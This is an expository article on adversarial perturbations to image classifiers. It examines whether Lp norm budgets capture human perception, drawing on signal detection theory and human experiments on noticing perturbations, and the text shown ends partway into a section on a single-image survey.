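# Detection probability in place of norm bounds for adversarial perturbations

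## What a norm bound assumes and how noticing is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. Most well-known cases involve images. An attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier now mislabels it, although a viewer sees what looks like the same photograph. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast method for making such images. It works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. In the paper's demonstration, that amount was the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and it was enough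 to change the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

Researchers studying defences have mostly fixed a maximum perturbation size and then measured how often the model still answers correctly. They measure size with a mathematical norm, and many papers treat the size limit as a limit on visibility too. Whether it limits visibility depends on observers, and can be tested with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people report.

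### Norms and budgets

An Lp norm condenses a perturbation into one number. It raises the absolute change in each colour value to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. As p grows, the largest change increasingly determines the result, and L∞ is the largest change alone. Researchers also use L0, which counts the values that changed, though it is not strictly a norm.

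A four-pixel grey image has intensities 100, 120, 140 and 160 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes every pixel by two levels, which gives 102, 118, 142 and 158. Another changes only the last pixel, raising it to 164.

| | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| One pixel moved by 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two changes are equally large in the L2 norm, but the first is twice as large as the second in the L1 norm and half as large in the L∞ norm. A limit of 3 on the L∞ norm allows only the first change, while a limit of 5 on the L1 norm allows only the second. Choosing p therefore involves a judgement about which changes count as alike.

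The limit is called the budget, written ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of defended image classifiers with fixed budgets. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of photographs 32 pixels across, and 4/255 on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The L2 budget on the CIFAR images is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These budgets were unchanged in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track, 38 on CIFAR-100, 30 on ImageNet and 20 on the CIFAR-10 L2 track. Models are scored by robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under the strongest attack found within the budget. On the CIFAR-10 L∞ track, the defended models average 87.5% accuracy on untouched images and 53.4% under attack.

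An L2 budget of 0.5 allows very different changes to a CIFAR image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. An attacker can change every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by 127 levels. These two changes may not be equally hard to see.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the size of the bound on the precision of image storage. If a sensor or file format discards everything finer than one level in 255, they argued, a classifier should not respond to changes finer than that. This argument is sound, but it covers only changes of less than one level, and the CIFAR budget is eight. In the same paper, they also used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, on the MNIST handwritten digits. They defended this choice on the grounds that people can read such digits without difficulty, which is a different standard.

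The second standard, that the change must not alter the correct label, is the official one. Croce and colleagues adopted budgets from earlier work on the understanding that every image within them should keep its true label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the same assumption behind most defence research. But an image can keep its label through changes that anybody would notice, such as heavy film grain added to a picture of a cat.

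Invisibility is a stronger requirement, and the literature uses both. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They adopted the L∞ limit as a natural choice and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) notes that human imperceptibility is hard to measure, so researchers approximate it with a p-norm. Croce and colleagues use both standards. They say they chose the budgets with labels in mind, but they distinguish ordinary image corruptions from Lp perturbations because the corruptions are "not imperceptible".

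Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, noted that canonical thresholds for the norm bound had emerged and knew of no stated reasons for them. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the choice as often arbitrary and usually justified by looking at some examples. It sets ε to the value at which the model's accuracy falls to a third of normal, which makes attacks comparable but does not measure whether viewers notice the perturbation.

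For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote which noise levels were "imperceivable". They accepted 16/255 for L∞ and 2 for L2, which are twice and four times the CIFAR budgets, respectively. Their images were quite different from CIFAR photographs, so the two sets of limits do not contradict each other, but neither can be applied to the other's images. For CIFAR-10, *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) treats 8/255 as imperceptible, 32/255 as clearly perceptible, and 16/255 as a middle level at which only some images look altered.

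Recent papers are more careful about calling perturbations imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) calls its 8/255 perturbations small but "not strictly imperceptible", and reports that close inspection reveals them on a minority of items. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not describe its perturbations of 8/255 to 32/255 as imperceptible.

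### The bound as a step function

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) puts the usual assumption in geometric terms: the region of imperceptible changes is a small ball around the original image. Taken at its word, that is a statement about the probability that someone notices a perturbation δ:

P(notice δ) = 0 if ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

P(notice δ) = 1 if ‖δ‖p > ε

Probably no one believes this literally. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used software package, already described a larger ε as making a perturbation easier for a human to detect, which treats detection as a matter of degree. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) proposed thinking in terms of a "probability of distinguishability". The step function also leaves out two factors that the paper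 says affect noticing, which are how long a person looks and whether the person has any motive to search for differences.

The scoring nonetheless works as if the step were real. At a budget of 8/255, a model that fails under a change of 7.9 levels loses the whole point, while one that fails only at 8.1 loses nothing. The choice of budget can change which defence looks best. Risse and colleagues compared four defended networks on CIFAR-10, and the one trained on adversarial examples had the lowest error at ε = 1/255 and the highest at 8/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report the same instability on a larger scale in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they moved the L2 budget away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places.

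### Measuring whether someone notices

The alternative to a step is a psychometric function, a curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability of a given response. What the curve means depends on the task. For images, the strength might be ε and the response "altered".

In a yes/no task, the viewer sees one image at a time, some altered and some untouched, and says whether each is altered. The experimenter records the hit rate, which is the share of altered images reported as altered, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of untouched images reported as altered. In a same/different task, the viewer sees two images and says whether they differ, so a false alarm means calling an identical pair different. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the viewer must pick which of two images is altered, so guessing gives 50% correct.

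These tasks correspond to different threats. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who needs an image that nobody can tell apart from a particular original and one who only needs an image that does not look suspicious. An experiment that shows the original next to the altered copy is relevant to the first attacker. The yes/no task with single images is a closer match for the second, who can count on the original being absent.

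A hit rate on its own says very little. A viewer who reports 60% of altered images, and also 60% of untouched ones, has noticed nothing. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for such data, handles this by splitting performance into two parts. Each image produces some amount of internal evidence that it is altered, and the amount varies randomly from one presentation to the next. For untouched images the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For altered images the curve moves to the right by a distance d′, the viewer's sensitivity. The viewer says "altered" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Sensitivity then follows from the two observed rates:

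d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

A viewer with 60% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.51, since z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.40) = −0.253. If the same viewer becomes cautious and accepts only 5% false alarms, d′ is still 0.51 because the evidence in the images has not changed. But z(0.05) is −1.645, so the hit rate falls to z = −1.645 + 0.507 = −1.138, or about 13%. With 80% false alarms, the viewer would catch 91%. The "detection rate" for the same viewer and perturbation can thus be 13%, 60% or 91%, depending on how many false alarms the viewer accepts.

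The cautious viewer's misses also don't show that the perturbation is invisible. Wiens (2008) makes this point in *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* about pictures that people deny having seen. An unreported stimulus fell below the viewer's criterion, which is not evidence that d′ is zero.

Forced choice largely removes the problem. The viewer compares the two images and picks the one with the stronger evidence. The difference between two independent values drawn from bell curves of unit spread follows a bell curve with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the probability of a correct choice is Φ(d′/√2). Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 0.51 gives 64% correct. A d′ of 1 gives 76%, the figure quoted in *Visual Temporal Contrast Sensitivity in the Behaving Mouse*, which uses d′ = 1 as its threshold. In a yes/no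 test with equal numbers of altered and untouched images, the viewer with d′ = 0.51 would score 60% correct when neutral and only 54% when cautious. Percentages from different tasks are therefore comparable only after conversion. The simple formula for d′ does not apply to same/different results, which also require a model of how the viewer compares the two images.

Forced choice also has drawbacks. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) reports that yes/no threshold estimates are only 25–50% as variable as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials, partly because a guess in a forced-choice trial is right half the time. The paper therefore keeps the yes/no task and estimates the false-alarm rate along with sensitivity. To show the risk of ignoring false alarms, it gives three psychometric functions that share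 one sensitivity curve and differ only in false-alarm rate, which is 2.5%, 10% or 40%. A researcher who took the 50% "yes" point as the threshold would find it at a d′ of 1.96, 1.28 and 0.25 respectively, and might well report three thresholds for the same sensitivity.

The just-noticeable difference is a point of this sort. It is the change that produces a conventional response rate, not, as the name suggests, the smallest change a person can detect. People still detect smaller changes, but less often. In *Superior Visual Timing Sensitivity*, a study of expert drummers, viewers judged which of two events came first. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers and defined the just-noticeable difference as half the timing change needed to move "left first" responses from 25% to 75%. Using 40% and 60% instead would have given a smaller just-noticeable difference from the same curve.

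### The dispute over sensory thresholds

The idea of a sharp boundary is much older than adversarial examples. Early psychophysicists assumed that every observer has an internal threshold and that a stimulus below it gives the observer no information. In the version known as high-threshold theory, noise alone never crosses the threshold, so a false alarm is always a guess.

In this theory, the hit rate is p + (1 − p)F, where p is the probability that the perturbation crosses the threshold and F is the rate of guessing "altered" when nothing does. For the viewer above, with 60% hits and 40% false alarms, p is one third. If F drops to 5%, the theory predicts a hit rate of about 37%, while signal detection theory predicts 13%. Both theories fit the original pair of rates exactly, so distinguishing them requires testing the viewer under a different criterion.

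Another way to separate them is to ask for a second guess. The observer sees several intervals, only one of which contains the stimulus, and names a first and a second choice. If high-threshold theory is right, a wrong first choice means that the stimulus never registered, so the second choice is a random guess among the rest. If evidence is graded, the correct interval will often have the second-strongest evidence. Swets and colleagues ran this test in vision with four intervals and found second choices better than chance, as *Contrast discrimination* recounts. The simplest signal detection theory also fit their data poorly. A good fit required the evidence to become more variable as the stimulus grew stronger, with its standard deviation rising about a quarter as much as its mean.

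Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010), in *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, repeated the test with touch. Five people felt a brief vibration on the index finger in one of three intervals, at a strength that gave about 78% correct first choices. In the 223 trials where the first choice was wrong, the second was right 150 times, or 67%, where guessing would give 50%. With weaker vibrations, the second choice was right in 536 of 932 such trials, or 58%, a smaller margin but still well beyond what luck would explain. The samples are tiny, though every participant scored above 50%.

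The choice of detection theory can change a threshold estimate. In *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024) trained seven mice to signal whether they had seen a dim flash, then analysed the same responses with high-threshold theory and with signal detection theory. The high-threshold estimates, with the customary correction for guessing, spanned a 13-fold range and varied with each animal's bias towards "yes". Estimates based on d′ = 1 spanned a sixfold range and did not depend on the bias, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in eyesight came from differences in willingness to respond.

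Results of this kind led most psychophysicists to drop the high threshold, and Wiens writes that contemporary psychophysics has abandoned the concept of a sensory threshold. Perez and colleagues accept, however, that a much lower threshold, below which nothing registers, could coexist with their results, and they cite earlier work in which very weak vibrations were all about equally detectable. Wiens also notes that people describe their experience of masked pictures as graded, but describe it as all or nothing in studies of the attentional blink (a brief lapse in attention after seeing a first target). These reports are about how sharp seeing feels, which is separate from how d′ grows.

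An S-shaped curve does not by itself refute a threshold. Suppose a viewer has a sharp threshold on every trial, but its position varies with attention and fatigue. If those positions follow a bell curve around ε = 8, the share of trials on which a perturbation exceeds the threshold traces a smooth S centred on 8 as the perturbation grows. Classical theorists read the S-shaped curve this way. Averaging over people has the same effect, since a hundred viewers with different sharp thresholds also produce a smooth group curve. Variation in the criterion can do the same. In simulations, *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* found that large shifts in the criterion from trial to trial flatten the curve much as internal noise does. The argument against the high threshold therefore rests on second choices and changes of criterion rather than on slopes alone.

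Whether a sensory threshold exists matters less for a benchmark than for a theory of the senses. A fixed budget needs a threshold that is the same across trials, viewers and pictures. If the threshold varies, a perturbation of a given size is noticed with some intermediate probability, just as it would be if there were no threshold. It is safe to assume zero probability of detection inside the norm ball only where the display or file format erases the change entirely. That is the storage argument again, and it applies only to changes of less than one level.

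### Two claims that come apart

The probability of noticing a perturbation δ can be written as ψ(v(δ)), where v measures how strong the perturbation is to the eye and ψ is the psychometric function that converts strength into probability. A norm bound assumes that v is an Lp norm and that ψ is a step function at ε, and either assumption can fail without the other.

The assumption about v concerns which changes are equally visible. To test it, researchers can compare different kinds of change at the same norm, or adjust each kind until it is just noticeable and see whether the norms agree. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used the second method and found that no pixel norm matched human judgement. Gilmer and colleagues give a simple example that also casts doubt on the assumption. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but a large one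 in any Lp norm. In a row of pixels that alternate between black and white, this shift changes every value by the full 255 levels.

ψ describes how sharply visibility rises with the strength of a change. To measure it, the experimenter holds the kind of change fixed, varies its strength, and records both hits and false alarms. Even if some norm ranked all changes perfectly by visibility, visibility could rise so gradually that no ε separates unseen changes from seen ones. There might also be a sharp boundary that does not have the shape of any Lp ball.

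Pooling data from different kinds of change can make one failure look like the other. If fine noise becomes visible abruptly at ε = 4 and a smooth tint abruptly at ε = 12, an experiment that shows equal numbers of both and plots detection against ε will record 0% below 4, 50% between 4 and 12, and 100% above 12. With ten more kinds of change, each with its own sharp threshold, the steps would merge into a gradual S-shaped curve, even though no viewer was unsure about any image.

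## Testing every pixel norm against just-noticeable changes

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) looked for images that are close in a norm but look different, the reverse of the one-pixel shift. They asked people online to name what small images showed. They report 299 participants in the abstract, but the groups in the full text add up to 399.

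### Naming an image and noticing a change

Sharif and colleagues tested three norms. For each, they prepared original images, adversarial examples meant to look like the originals, and adversarial examples meant to look different. Each participant saw only one type of image. For L0, they used MNIST digits. An attack algorithm made the similar-looking examples by changing 4.9% of the pixels on average. A team member made the different-looking ones by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible (4.5% on average) to make both people and the classifier misread the digit.

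The L2 and L∞ experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs and fixed the size of the change. One version of the attack favoured images with high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, and the other favoured low SSIM. This score compares two images patch by patch for brightness, contrast and pattern. The table gives the share of images that participants named correctly.

| Size of change | Originals | Meant to look alike | Meant to look different |
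|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So a norm limit does not guarantee that an image keeps its label, but Sharif and colleagues tested generous limits. Their L∞ distance of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, three times RobustBench's L∞ budget, and their L2 distance of 6 is twelve times its L2 budget. They accept that a lower limit might protect the label, though it might also stop attacks from fooling the model.

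The experiment provides much less evidence about whether people notice changes. Participants who saw the hand-edited digits got 97% of them wrong, yet were almost as confident as those who saw the originals. Someone who confidently reads an edited 4 as a 9 has probably not noticed any tampering. People can also notice a change and still name the image correctly. Sharif and colleagues call naming a proxy for similarity and point out that a study of inconspicuous attacks would have to test whether people can tell altered images from unaltered ones.

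In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues show that people can see changes that a naming test would miss. In one of their experiments, 300 people named MNIST digits and rated how similar pairs of digits looked, from 0 to 10. They named 94% of the altered digits correctly, against 97% of the untouched ones, and the amount of change did not predict their errors. But it did predict how similar they rated the altered digits to the originals, and this rating fell by nearly two points from the least altered digits to the most altered.

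### The central hypothesis

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on whether people notice changes to images. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same data. They had surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. About half of these did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

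The 2019 paper states the assumption as a "central hypothesis" that a single p works for every image. Each image x₀ would then have a threshold r(x₀), and an ideal observer, who stands for the median person, would notice the difference between x₀ and another image exactly when their distance in the p-norm is at least r(x₀).

The threshold may vary from picture to picture, so the hypothesis is weaker than the benchmark assumption of one ε for a whole dataset. Evidence against the hypothesis is therefore also evidence against the benchmark assumption. The hypothesis combines two assumptions, a shared norm and a sharp boundary, and the experiment mainly tests the first.

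The team used three photographs that are popular in adversarial research, a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square and so made up of 268,203 colour values. For each photograph they chose ten perturbation directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of change, and a strength a multiplies it. In eight of the directions, every affected value moves by exactly a levels, upwards if it started below 128 and downwards otherwise, so nothing runs off the end of the scale. Two of these eight change a single red value. Four change 288 values each:

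- the red values of 288 scattered pixels
- all three colours of 96 scattered pixels
- 288 red values around the animal's eyes
- all three colours in a central box of 8 × 12 pixels

Another direction changes a central box of 101 × 101 pixels (30,603 values), and the eighth changes the whole image. The last two directions come from real attacks on the Inception V3 classifier. One is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the other is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of a similar kind.

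Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk started each trial with the untouched photograph. Each press of the right arrow key raised the strength by one step, and the left arrow lowered it. They submitted the image when the change became just noticeable to them. They did not know the pattern in advance or the strength they had reached, but they could go back to the original. For the eight constructed directions, they could give up if they saw no change at a strength of 128.

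Four further trials checked whether participants were paying attention. In these, the photograph stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. The team kept only participants who submitted between steps 18 and 22 in all four trials, which left 42 of the 68.

### A test that needs no value of p

If the 1-norm matched perception, just-noticeable images would all lie at the same 1-norm distance from the original. For the panda, the median distance was 1,068,581 in the gradient-sign direction and 8,928 for the scattered three-colour dots. The 2-norm and the ∞-norm did better, but their distances still differed between perturbations. Median 2-norm distances for the macaw were 1,049 for projected gradient descent and 4,402 for the change to the whole image. For the cat, the ∞-norm distance was 35 for the small box and 12 for the large one. The 0-norm can be ruled out immediately because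 it ignores the strength of a change.

Testing one p at a time would never rule out all of them. The way round this is to compare perturbations that change equally many values by equal amounts. If a perturbation changes s values by a levels each, its norm is

‖δ‖p = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

If two patterns have the same s, the factor s^(1/p) is the same for both, for every p. Their norms are then equal exactly when their strengths a are equal, so the central hypothesis predicts that both become noticeable at the same a.

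On the cat image, the median strength was 62 for the scattered red dots and 37 for changes to the red values around the eyes. Both patterns change 288 values. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, gave a p-value of about 0.00001. On the panda image, the median was 57.5 for scattered red dots and 31 for dots that changed all three colours, and the p-value was 0.0002. Both p-values fall below the stricter threshold that the team set because they ran nine tests.

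The dots and the eye pattern contain the same list of absolute changes, 288 of size a and the rest zero. Any formula that uses only this list, and ignores where the changes fall and in which colour, must give both patterns the same score. Combining pixel norms, for example by requiring an image to pass both an L2 limit and an L∞ limit, therefore would not distinguish them either.

A third prediction, which also holds for every p, is that changing more values should make the change noticeable at a lower strength. This was mostly true, but on the panda the large box became noticeable at a median strength of 6 and the change to the whole image only at 9.5, even though the whole-image change affects nearly nine times as many values. The team suggest that the black-and-white fur made the edge of the box stand out.

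We can also take two patterns that change different numbers of values and solve for the p that gives both the same norm at their median settings. For the cat's two boxes, p is about 4.4. For the panda, pairing the whole-image change with the red dots gives about 3.8, and pairing it with the three-colour dots gives about 5.8. No positive p fits the panda's large box and whole image. These values suggest roughly how people weigh the number of changes against their size, but no single norm fits all the pairs.

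### Other distances and the case for the 3-norm

The team also tried three measures that are not pixel norms. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, and here the images were treated as histograms. For the cat image, this distance was much larger for just-noticeable changes to the whole image than for just-noticeable changes to the small box. SSIM scores also differed between images with just-noticeable changes in different directions.

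The third measure was the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for projected gradient descent. This comparison puts network features at a disadvantage because the team computed the attack against the same network, and an attack that changes a network's output is likely to change its internal representation a lot. The test provides little evidence about learned distances such as LPIPS, which researchers fit to human judgements. *RAID* reports both LPIPS and SSIM for its images, but treats a low distance as evidence of low measured distortion, not of invisibility.

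None of the measures fitted, but the 2019 paper also tests which came closest. For each photograph, it divides every just-noticeable image's distance from the photograph by the photograph's distance from a black image, pools the results across participants and directions, and takes their standard deviation. The 3-norm was best by this criterion.

Dividing by the photograph's norm puts the measures on a common scale but does not make their spreads comparable. A sparse change is a tiny fraction of the photograph's 1-norm and a much larger fraction of its ∞-norm. If most perturbations have values close to zero under a norm, the standard deviation of those values will be small even when they differ by large factors. The cat's two boxes show this effect, with the photograph replaced by a uniform mid-grey image for simplicity.

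| | 1-norm | 3-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small box, strength 35 | 10,080 | 231 | 35 |
| Large box, strength 12 | 367,236 | 375 | 12 |
| Larger value ÷ smaller value | 36 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Standard deviation after the division | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

The 1-norm has the smallest standard deviation even though its two values differ by a factor of 36. The original criterion could therefore have favoured the 3-norm over the ∞-norm for reasons unrelated to eyesight. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would avoid this problem.

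In 2020, Sen and colleagues fixed the problem by taking the median just-noticeable distance in each direction and dividing the largest of the ten medians by the smallest. A perfect measure would have a ratio of 1, and rescaling a measure doesn't change its ratio.

| | 2-norm | 3-norm | ∞-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 142.6 | 17.8 | 14.0 |
| Macaw | 95.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Cat | 89.7 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

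The 1-norm, earth mover's distance and SSIM all scored in the thousands or worse, and the network distances scored in the hundreds. The 3-norm still scored best on two photographs, but the ∞-norm did better on the panda. The 2020 paper compared only p = 1, 2, 3 and ∞, so some value between 3 and ∞ might do better than either.

A weakness of the ratio is that it depends entirely on the two most extreme directions. For every photograph, the ratio for the 2-norm is about eight times that for the 3-norm, which is the factor to expect if one extreme is a single changed value and the other is the whole image. About half of the participants gave up on the single-value changes, so the data for that extreme are poor.

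The four cat medians already mentioned, which involve no single-value changes, provide a small check. Across the red dots, the eye pattern and the two boxes, the just-noticeable distance varies by a factor of 1.8 in the 3-norm, 3.5 in the 2-norm and 5.2 in the ∞-norm. The 3-norm's advantage therefore looks real but modest, and it fits with models of vision, which commonly combine local signals with an exponent of 3 or 4. It would not justify a 3-norm budget, because the dots and the eye pattern still differ by a factor of 1.7 under every p. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, attacks still mostly use p = 1, 2 or ∞.

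### From settings to a detection curve

Participants given the same direction submitted quite different strengths. This spread is useful information, although the central hypothesis treats it as noise around an ideal observer. Someone who first notices a change at strength 40 should also notice it at 50, so the share of people whose setting is at or below a given strength estimates the share who would notice a change of that strength. Plotting this share against strength gives a detection curve for the population.

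Researchers who study image and video compression already read such data this way. In *Large-scale crowdsourced subjective assessment of picturewise just noticeable difference*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat a person's threshold, the smallest distortion they notice, as a random variable. The share of viewers who notice nothing at a given level of compression is then the share whose threshold lies above that level. They collected 61,030 thresholds from 503 online workers for 1,008 photographs.

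Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?*, provide a check on this reading. They asked people to compare original videos with versions compressed to a level at which earlier threshold measurements predicted that 75% of viewers would notice no difference. A rating of 5 meant "imperceptible", and 4 meant perceptible but not annoying. If three quarters of viewers give a 5 and the rest a 4, the average is 4.75. The observed average was 4.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.64 to 4.93. The two averages agree well, although a test with 20 participants could not have caught a small discrepancy.

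The curve also changes how to read the 2020 paper's cat example. With the small box on the cat, Inception V3 switches its answer to "lynx" at strength 20, and the median participant noticed the change at 35. Sen and colleagues conclude that a defence built for an L∞ budget of 8 ignores dangerous attacks between 20 and 35, which people cannot tell from the original. But 35 is a median, so nearly half of the participants may already have noticed the box at 34. Attacks in this range have some chance of escaping notice, and that chance falls as the strength rises. The budget of 8 also allows changes that people notice. On the panda, the median participant noticed the gradient-sign pattern at an L∞ distance of 4.

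People who gave up without seeing a change at 128 need separate treatment, because their thresholds are known only to be above 128. These right-censored results made up 13.2% of all settings in the experiment, but 50.8% and 51.6% in the two single-value directions. In those two directions, the pooled curve ends just below one half, so it never reaches the median.

The table of ratios above leaves out the participants who gave up, which makes single-value changes look easier to see than they are. If 21 of 42 participants give up in a single-value direction, the median of the remaining 21 is the strength by which only about a quarter of the whole group had noticed the change. The ratio then compares this 25% point with 50% points in other directions.

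Sen and colleagues also calculated the ratios from the first quartile, the strength by which a quarter of all participants had noticed the change, so that they compared the same point of the curve in every direction. They counted the threshold as infinite when a participant gave up. The 3-norm's ratio falls to 5.7 on the macaw and 7.6 on the cat, while the ∞-norm's rises to 21.6 and 24.2. On the panda, the ∞-norm still has the smaller ratio, 17.1 compared with 20.3 for the 3-norm.

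### Whether each direction has a sharp threshold

The experiment refutes a single norm bound for all directions, but it doesn't show whether visibility rises abruptly or gradually within each direction. Each participant gave only one setting per direction and photograph, so people with different sharp thresholds could produce the same spread of settings as people who share one gradual curve.

Telling these cases apart requires many trials with the same person, the same pattern and several fixed strengths. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues ran such trials for *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017). Observers saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and picked the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the share of correct answers and took the strength that gave 75% correct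 as the threshold.

The experimenters measured the strength of each change by its 2-norm. If that norm determined visibility, the threshold would be the same in every direction. They used models of vision to choose the directions that should be most and least visible in each photograph, and the best model found directions with very different thresholds. The 2-norm therefore also fails to predict visibility in forced-choice tests on a calibrated screen. Their analysis used only the thresholds, not the steepness of the detection curves, so it doesn't show how sharp the thresholds are. Even a steepness estimate could not have ruled out a sharp threshold that drifts from trial to trial.

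### How much the procedure matters

Participants always began with the untouched photograph and increased the perturbation in small steps. *A Design Space of Vision Science Methods for Visualization Research* (2020) warns that when a stimulus rises steadily, people can get used to it and become less sensitive, or start to predict when the change will appear and respond too early. Either error could shift the strengths reported for a direction, so the medians should not be used directly as perturbation budgets.

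The comparison between equal-sized patterns is more reliable. Someone who tends to stop after a certain number of key presses will submit similar strengths for every pattern, which would hide a difference between the dots and the eyes rather than create one. The trial order is a bigger concern. The team shuffled it once and gave everyone the same sequence, so practice or tiredness could have affected some patterns more than others.

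In *Subjective Assessment of Global Picture-Wise Just Noticeable Difference*, Lin, Jenadeleh and colleagues compared adjustment by arrow keys with a search procedure in which viewers only judge whether a given pair of images differs. The two methods gave similar thresholds, though the search was slightly more sensitive. Adjustment took 12 seconds per threshold, and the search took 21. The display made more difference than the method, as viewers were about twice as sensitive when the original and altered images alternated rapidly in the same place as when they stood side by side. The Wisconsin participants instead stepped through a sequence and had to remember the original or return to it, so their settings are specific to that way of viewing.

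Deciding that a change has become just noticeable is also a yes/no judgement, and *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) warns that such judgements are exceptionally prone to response bias. The attention checks gave partial protection, because the team excluded anyone who submitted a photograph well before step 20 and so reported a change that had not happened. But the checks give no false-alarm rate for the main trials, so nobody can calculate d′ from the settings. Excluding hasty participants may also have left a group more cautious than the general public, with higher thresholds.

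The team had no control over screens, lighting or viewing distance. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, where participants watched at home, people from the same household tended to show similar biases, while people with the same television in different homes did not. Viewing conditions may explain this, though many of the pairs were couples and may also have shared habits. Differences in viewing conditions would make the population curve look more gradual. They do not explain the gap between the dots and the eyes well, because each person viewed both patterns in the same experiment.

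Sen and colleagues acknowledge a further limit, which is that their participants could see the original image. Their task suits an attacker whose image must pass for one particular photograph. An inspector who has never seen the original would probably miss more, but equal norms do not mean equal visibility for that inspector either. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test in which ten people each saw 40 images from four attacks, all with the same L∞ budget of 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because all 40 images were altered and everyone had to choose exactly half, these percentages rank the attacks by visibility but do not measure how often a person would notice any of them.

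## How often people spot perturbations of increasing strength

Unlike participants in the arrow-key experiment, someone who checks incoming images usually has no original to compare them with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) came closer to that situation by asking people about single images in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Most of their paper concerns adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on adversarial examples but lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. They added the survey to find out how noticeable the perturbation strengths used in such research are to people.

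### Single images at five strengths

The survey had 330 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each judged whether 50 images were perturbed. The images were ten bird photographs, 224 pixels square, in five versions: one untouched and four altered with L∞ budgets (ε) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. One form of the survey used attacks on the classifier ResNet50, and the other used attacks on DenseNet121. Before starting, participants saw an example at ε = 8 and another at ε = 1, each with an untouched image, so they knew what the noise looked like and that it could be hard to see.

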